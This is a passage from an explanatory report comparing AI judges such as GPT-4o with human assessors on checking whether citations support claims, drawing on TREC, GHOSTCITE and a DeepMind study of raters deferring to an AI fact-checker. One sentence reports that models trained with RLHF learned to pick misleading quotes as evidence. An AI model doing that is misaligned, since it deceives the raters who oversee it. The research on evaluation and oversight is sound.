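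An independent human judge reassessed 537 cases in which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed. In the cases from the 22 questions judged from scratch, the judge sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%, and chose a third label in the rest. If we trust this judge, and assume that GPT-4o and the assessor were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4o was right in about 78% of all cases and the assessors in about 70%. These estimates rest on one person's judgment, but they suggest that even careful, trained assessors are not a perfect standard.

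Some assessors did not read the passage carefully, and others seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o instead confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. When GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed, a second model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o much more often. Two models may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person.

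Newer comparisons also favor models. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B ranked systems in much the same order as NIST's assessors, though its scores varied more on individual questions. Seo and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge in their citation audit. Its agreement with the majority verdict of three people, adjusted for chance, was between 0.79 and 0.88, depending on what it was classifying.

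In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90.2% of 102 claims and with another on 95.0% of 101 claims. The two annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labeled. These figures can't be compared directly with the 56% for GPT-4o, because this audit used two labels and NIST used three. GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed most about partial support.

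### Judging a reference without its source

Models did badly on a similar-sounding task. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models whether each of 100 entries from the reference lists of published papers was valid. Half were real, and the other half had serious errors or pointed to works that nobody could find. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The best one reached 56% by calling almost everything invalid, including 44 of the 50 real references.

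The results don't contradict those from TREC, because the tasks are different. A TREC judge receives a sentence and a passage and only has to compare them. The models in Xu and colleagues' test received an author, a title and a publication, and had to work out whether such a work exists. A fabricated reference can look exactly like a real one, so reading it closely doesn't help. The models had online search enabled, but obscure works can be hard to find, so a failed search doesn't prove that a work doesn't exist.

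The test may also have been unusually hard, because the papers' authors and reviewers had already missed the bad references. The models all date from December 2024 to September 2025, so current ones may do better.

Looking references up in a database worked much better than asking a model to judge them. Xu and colleagues built software that compared the titles of 2.2 million references with bibliographic databases and web search results. It flagged 2,530 of them, and people confirmed that 739 were invalid. The researchers found no invalid references among 400 that the software had passed. The flagged references still took 16 research assistants about a month to review, with at least two checks on each.

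AI judges of answers can face the same difficulty as the models in this test. *CiteGuard* (2025) notes that these judges often need an excerpt from the cited source, which may not be available, and proposes letting them search for evidence. A company that gives an AI judge only the text of an answer can expect results closer to those of the reference test than to those of TREC.

### What a chosen passage leaves out

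Raters who are shown only one passage, as GopherCite's annotators were, do not see the rest of the page. TREC's results do not address this problem, because the assessors and GPT-4o saw the same short extract. A model that selects its own evidence can also learn to choose misleading quotes, as Wen and colleagues' models did after RLHF.

Showing evidence on both sides is a partial solution. The design in *Attribution Gradients* splits a complicated sentence into simple claims and shows excerpts that support or contradict each one. Readers can jump from an excerpt to its place in the original document. A rater checking the Harrow Bridge's opening date could see both the sentence that gives 1931 and the paragraph that corrects it. But if the software misses the correction, a rater in a hurry may not follow the link to look for it.

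It also helps if the model that wrote the answer does not choose the evidence. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues built a separate AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind that searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotes and then gives a verdict. They tested whether it helped Prolific raters judge the accuracy of sentences from Gemini's answers. They also let the raters do their own research online and warned them that the quotes might be misleading or insufficient.

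### Do raters defer to the model's verdict?

The fact-checker alone judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters working without it were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of several raters. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with ten groups of about 72 people each, to find out which parts of the fact-checker's output would help people judge these sentences.

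| What raters saw | Raters correct when the AI's verdict was right | Raters correct when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Raters deferred to the AI's verdict. It helped them most when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so it did not clearly improve their overall accuracy. Search results and quotes without a verdict helped when the AI was right, did no measurable harm when it was wrong, and raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Showing raters two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, also prevented them from deferring but did not make them more accurate.

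The TREC assessors may have deferred to GPT-4o too. They agreed with it 16 percentage points more often when they could see its label, but they also judged different questions in that condition, which could explain some of the difference. They still sometimes disagreed completely, and in both conditions GPT-4o found full support where the assessor found none in about 6% of cases.

The best results came from dividing the work between the fact-checker and human raters. Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident. For the other 280 sentences, 15% of the total, they used the majority verdict of several raters who saw the search results and quotes. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. A company could do the same with citations by sending annotators only those the model is unsure about. Annotators would have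 more time for each check, although they would get the hardest citations. This approach also relies on the model being unsure when it is wrong, because nobody would review its confident mistakes.

The benefit of showing evidence did not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, the accuracy of people working without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Search results and quotes no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and raters who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those who saw nothing from the AI.
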